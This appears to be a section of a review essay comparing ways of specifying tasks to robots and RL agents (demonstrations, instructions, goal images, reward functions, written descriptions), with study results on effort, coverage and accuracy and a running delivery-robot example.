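Soemers and colleagues compare formats by how hard they are to supply and how much of the environment they cover. Coordinates and short instructions are easy to supply but describe little of the environment. A demonstration is harder to get because it requires an expert in that environment, and it gives no information about the places the expert didn't visit. A written description needs no expert performance and can cover everything, so it may be both easier to supply and more complete than a demonstration.

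The argument is most convincing for games. The inventor of a board game can write down its rules before anyone has learned to play it well, whereas recording expert play requires a strong player and covers only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. But Soemers and colleagues do not measure the effort involved, and they acknowledge that designers of description languages have rarely measured how easy people find them to use.

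### When a person is already the expert

People can already do most household tasks, so nobody has to train an expert to demonstrate them. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot new skills from a single video of a person, without changing the robot's weights. At each step, their network estimates how far the robot has got through the demonstrated task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see next, and works out the movements that would produce that view.

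On tasks that required skills not in its training data, the robot succeeded 62% of the time. Acquiring each skill took 29 seconds on average, roughly the time needed to record the video. The best competing policy succeeded 56% of the time after training on 50 demonstrations per task, which operators recorded by controlling the robot remotely. Recording and training took 4.0 to 4.9 hours per task for the policies in this comparison. The extra training also reduced performance on earlier tasks, and even the least affected policy retained only 43% of its original performance on them.

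*Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) reports similar efficiency with one demonstration per task. Its robot learned 1,000 everyday tasks from less than 24 hours of human demonstrator time, or under 90 seconds per task.

Demonstrations are therefore easy to collect for many tasks that people can do themselves, but hard to collect if the task is beyond people or the environment is hard to reach. Each one also requires someone to perform the task at least once. A courier who walks to the north-east room just to record the route could deliver the parcel on the same trip. The recording is worthwhile if the robot will repeat the trip, if the courier was going anyway, or if the robot can use what it learns elsewhere. The robot in *HOST* could apply what it learned elsewhere to some extent, since its success rate fell by only 6 percentage points when the scene changed.

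### What a recording adds to words

A demonstration can also show things that nobody knows how to write down, such as how a towel behaves when someone folds it. *One-Shot Imitation Learning* (2017) argued for using demonstrations because robots couldn't yet get a precise description of a complex task through language. Language models have since weakened this argument, and Chen and colleagues point out that video doesn't show the contact forces that matter in delicate work.

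The best policy that received only an instruction succeeded about 17% of the time, 45 percentage points less often than *HOST*. The instructions were short, so this doesn't show that a video is better than a full description. The best earlier method that used the same video succeeded only about 19% of the time, so most of *HOST*'s advantage came from how it used the recording.

### Descriptions that the agent cannot use

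A written description can be just as useless if the agent misinterprets it. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) had Gemini 3 write reward functions from descriptions of the objective. Another language model wrote the descriptions while looking at the true reward's code, to make them as specific as possible. The researchers then compared how the true and generated rewards ranked 500 recorded episodes, using a score where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

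The scores varied widely with the objective. For controlling cars on a motorway, the score was 1.00 when the objective was only a high average speed, but 0.17 when it also included safe distances. For giving insulin to a diabetic patient, the score was 0.84 when the objective emphasised financial cost and the risk of death, and 0.21 when it emphasised health risks more generally.

The description already contained enough information for a much higher insulin score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had the model use the same description to choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, then fitted a reward function to its choices. This raised the score from 0.21 to 0.84. On the harder motorway objective, the score barely improved, from 0.17 to 0.20.

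People could make these comparisons instead, but that would take much longer than writing a description. The experiments with simulated human judgments used 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons per objective. At ten seconds each, 1,000 comparisons would take nearly three hours.

A reward function that looks reasonable may still not produce a working agent. For a kitchen task in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), in some cases only two of eight reward functions written by language models led to a policy that could finish the task.

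Studies of people teaching other people suggest that neither words nor demonstrations are always better. *Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a series of experiments, the first with 416 participants, in which language worked better than demonstration for complex concepts. But an earlier paper, *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020), found that demonstration held up better when teacher and learner perceived different things. Robots often perceive a scene differently from the people instructing them, so an instruction like "Use the door with the green notice" doesn't help a robot whose camera can't see the notice.

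### Coverage that changes no decision

Even an agent that understands a full description may not need most of it. For a single delivery, a complete rulebook and an accurate recording are each worth 6 to the robot, although the recording covers only one of the four rooms. The rulebook is worth more only when the robot has to deliver somewhere else.

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, modelled how reuse affects the value of a message. In their example, a speaker helps a listener choose mushrooms. An instruction names one mushroom to pick. A description gives the value of one feature, for example that being blue lowers a mushroom's value by 2. If the listener will make H choices, the value of a message is

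(1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices

When the listener had one choice to make, the best instruction earned an average reward of 1.75, the highest possible. When it had more choices to make, descriptions did better than instructions. Each situation offers three of nine mushrooms, so if every combination is equally likely, the named mushroom is available a third of the time. When it isn't, a listener that takes the instruction literally picks at random.

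These descriptions covered rewards, but the same reasoning applies to dynamics. A sentence about which door is open remains useful for every delivery until the doors change. It is also easy to correct, whereas a recording that shows the wrong door may have to be redone.

### One-off costs and costs per task

The time it takes to send a message can be a small part of its cost. If preparing an agent to use a format costs F, each message costs c and the agent performs n tasks, then

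average cost per task = F/n + c

Suppose that a compiler for descriptions of buildings costs 600, in the same units as the robot's rewards, and each description costs 1. Coordinates cost nothing, and the robot has already learned to use both formats. Over n deliveries, the net gain per delivery is 6 − 1 − 600/n with descriptions and 3 with coordinates. Descriptions therefore give a larger net gain only if the robot makes more than 300 deliveries.

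A language that covers more environments spreads the work of building its compiler across more of them, but in the experience of Soemers and colleagues, such languages tend to be harder to use. Simulators compiled from these languages also usually run more slowly than hand-written ones, so training takes more computing time.

The other formats also require one-off work, such as gathering experience of the environment for coordinates or labelling recordings with sentences for instructions. *HOST* needs only one short video per new task, but its training used 193,462 robot recordings and 5,847 human videos. When Chen and colleagues left out the first stage of training, which paired robot recordings with one another, the robot performed poorly.

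Behavioural foundation models train without rewards. By contrast, Grigsby and colleagues note that meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to adapt to new tasks, needs many different reward functions to generalise well. But behavioural foundation models may perform worse because they skip training on the final task. Jeen reports that forward-backward representations achieve about 80% of the performance of leading RL methods trained fully on each task.

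The effort needed to specify a task can vary greatly even within one model. Tirinzoni and colleagues can give their model a goal as a single state, but specifying a reward requires many labelled states, which is a lot of work if a person has to label them.

Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, put the standard practice at 50,000 labelled states per task. A person labelling one state per second would need almost 14 hours. In their method, the agent acts on the most promising reward function that fits the labels so far, and updates its estimate after every step. On three simulated robots, it matched the standard approach within five episodes, or 5,000 labels. That would still take a person about 83 minutes at the same rate, and the agent has to act in the environment before it knows the task.

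### How long people take, and how often they are right

People find goals easier to specify than rewards, but they don't necessarily specify them more accurately. In Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), *Goals vs. Rewards*, 15 people watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, blocks being stacked and a self-driving car carrying a passenger. They then had to specify an objective that would produce the same behaviour. For a goal, they selected facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they filled in a grid with scores for taking each action while each fact was true. Everyone used both formats in all three settings, which gave 45 goals and 45 rewards.

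Only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be more accurate. The most common mistake was to include something that was true only partway through, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot later puts it down. The difference disappeared in two follow-up studies.

| Study | Participants | Specifications in each format | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
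|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos highlight facts that stop being true | 5 | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Rewards depend on facts, not actions | 15 | 15 | 67% | 67% |

The main study's scoring slightly favoured rewards, because a reward counted as correct even if it also allowed some other behaviour, as 9% did, whereas an incomplete goal counted as wrong. Without those rewards, the figure would still have been 38%. The improvement in the first follow-up suggests that the interface may matter more than the choice between goals and rewards, although only five people took part.

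Goals took an average of 82 seconds to specify, and rewards took 149. Participants also rated the workload lower for goals (9.4 out of 20, against 12.7 for rewards), and 87% found goals easier. But goals took more time per correct answer. In the main study, total time divided by the number of correct answers was about 460 seconds for goals and 320 for rewards.

Another 15 people saw a goal or reward and chose which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. They were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards, and their speed did not differ significantly. Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The settings had only six or seven facts and no randomness, and a grid of scores would quickly become unmanageable in a real kitchen.

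*ImageInThat* (Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues, 2025) compared images with typed text as ways to instruct a robot. Ten participants gave instructions for four tasks in a simulated kitchen: storing food, sorting fruit, cooking a stir-fry and washing dishes. In one version, they dragged objects around a picture, and each change became a step on a timeline. In the other, they typed every step.

| Average per task | Images | Text |
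|---|---|---|
| Time | 110.8 s | 363.9 s |
| All errors | 2.26 | 2.55 |
| Missing steps | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Confidence that the robot would understand (out of 7) | 6.42 | 4.71 |

Specifying tasks with images took people less than a third of the time that typing them did. The difference in total errors wasn't statistically significant, but people left out significantly more steps when they typed. They also had to find words for similar objects and exact positions and remember where everything had moved, which one participant compared to "playing a game of blindfolded chess".

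Mahadevan and colleagues describe the test as the best case for images and the worst case for text. Participants had to type one step per object, although a language model could have worked out the steps from "put all the fruit in the bowl". They also couldn't speak their instructions, though speaking might have been faster than typing.

The times exclude preparation, which takes more work for images. The system must first identify every object and obtain a background picture for each combination of open and closed fixtures, so ten cupboards would require 1,024 pictures.

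### The formats side by side

The measured times in the table come from different tasks, so they give only a rough sense of scale and can't be used to rank the formats. The values in the last column are for a correct message that the robot understands perfectly.

| Format | Who supplies it | Cost per task | What it reveals | What it withholds | Value to the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
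| Coordinate | Anyone who knows the location | Seconds | Where to go | All dynamics; limits on the route | 3 |
| Instruction | Anyone who can state the aim | Seconds for a sentence; minutes for detailed steps | The aim, and any details the speaker adds | Usually the dynamics and exact amounts | 3, or 6 if it also names the open door |
| Goal image | Someone who can photograph or edit the scene | About 2 minutes for a series of edited kitchen images | The final arrangement | Dynamics, speed and the reasons for the arrangement | 3 |
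| Reward function | Someone who can score outcomes | About 2.5 minutes in a simple setting; hours if people label many states | The aim and its trade-offs | All dynamics | 3 |
| Description of dynamics | Someone who knows how the environment works | One sentence for a change; much longer for a new environment | How actions work | The aim | 0 alone; 3 more if the robot knows the room |
| Complete rulebook | Someone who knows the environment and the aim | Depends on complexity; short for a simple board game | All rewards and dynamics | Nothing | 6 |
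| Demonstration | Someone who can do the task in a suitable place | About 30 to 90 seconds for simple manipulation | One successful route and its effects | Other routes, the reasons for each action and often the forces | 6 if the doors haven't changed |

The table supports only part of the argument for written descriptions. A complete rulebook covers the most, but it doesn't always take less work to produce than a demonstration, since its writer may also have to visit the building to check the doors.

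### When each format makes sense

- A coordinate is the sensible choice when the agent knows the environment well and only the destination changes.
- An instruction suits a task that somebody can name easily, provided that the agent can see or safely guess the missing details. It is also a good choice for a task that the agent will do only once.
- A goal image is useful when the exact arrangement matters and would be tedious to describe. The picture should preferably come from the agent's own camera.
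- A reward function is worth the extra effort when the agent has to balance competing aims, such as speed and safety. The agent should already know the dynamics, and a program should be able to calculate the reward.
- A written description makes sense when hidden rules affect the best action and the agent can reliably use the text. A description complete enough to compile is worth preparing if many environments can share the compiler, or if a language model can write the simulator accurately.
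- A demonstration is best for a task that a person can do more easily than explain. The agent should expect to repeat the task under similar conditions, or be able to adapt what it sees to new ones.

Combining two messages that are easy to produce can be better than producing one complete message. In Yu and Mooney's experiments, adding a sentence to a demonstration saved roughly 50 demonstrations per task. The delivery robot can get the full value of 6 from the room's coordinates and the sentence "the right door is open", as long as somebody has checked the door.
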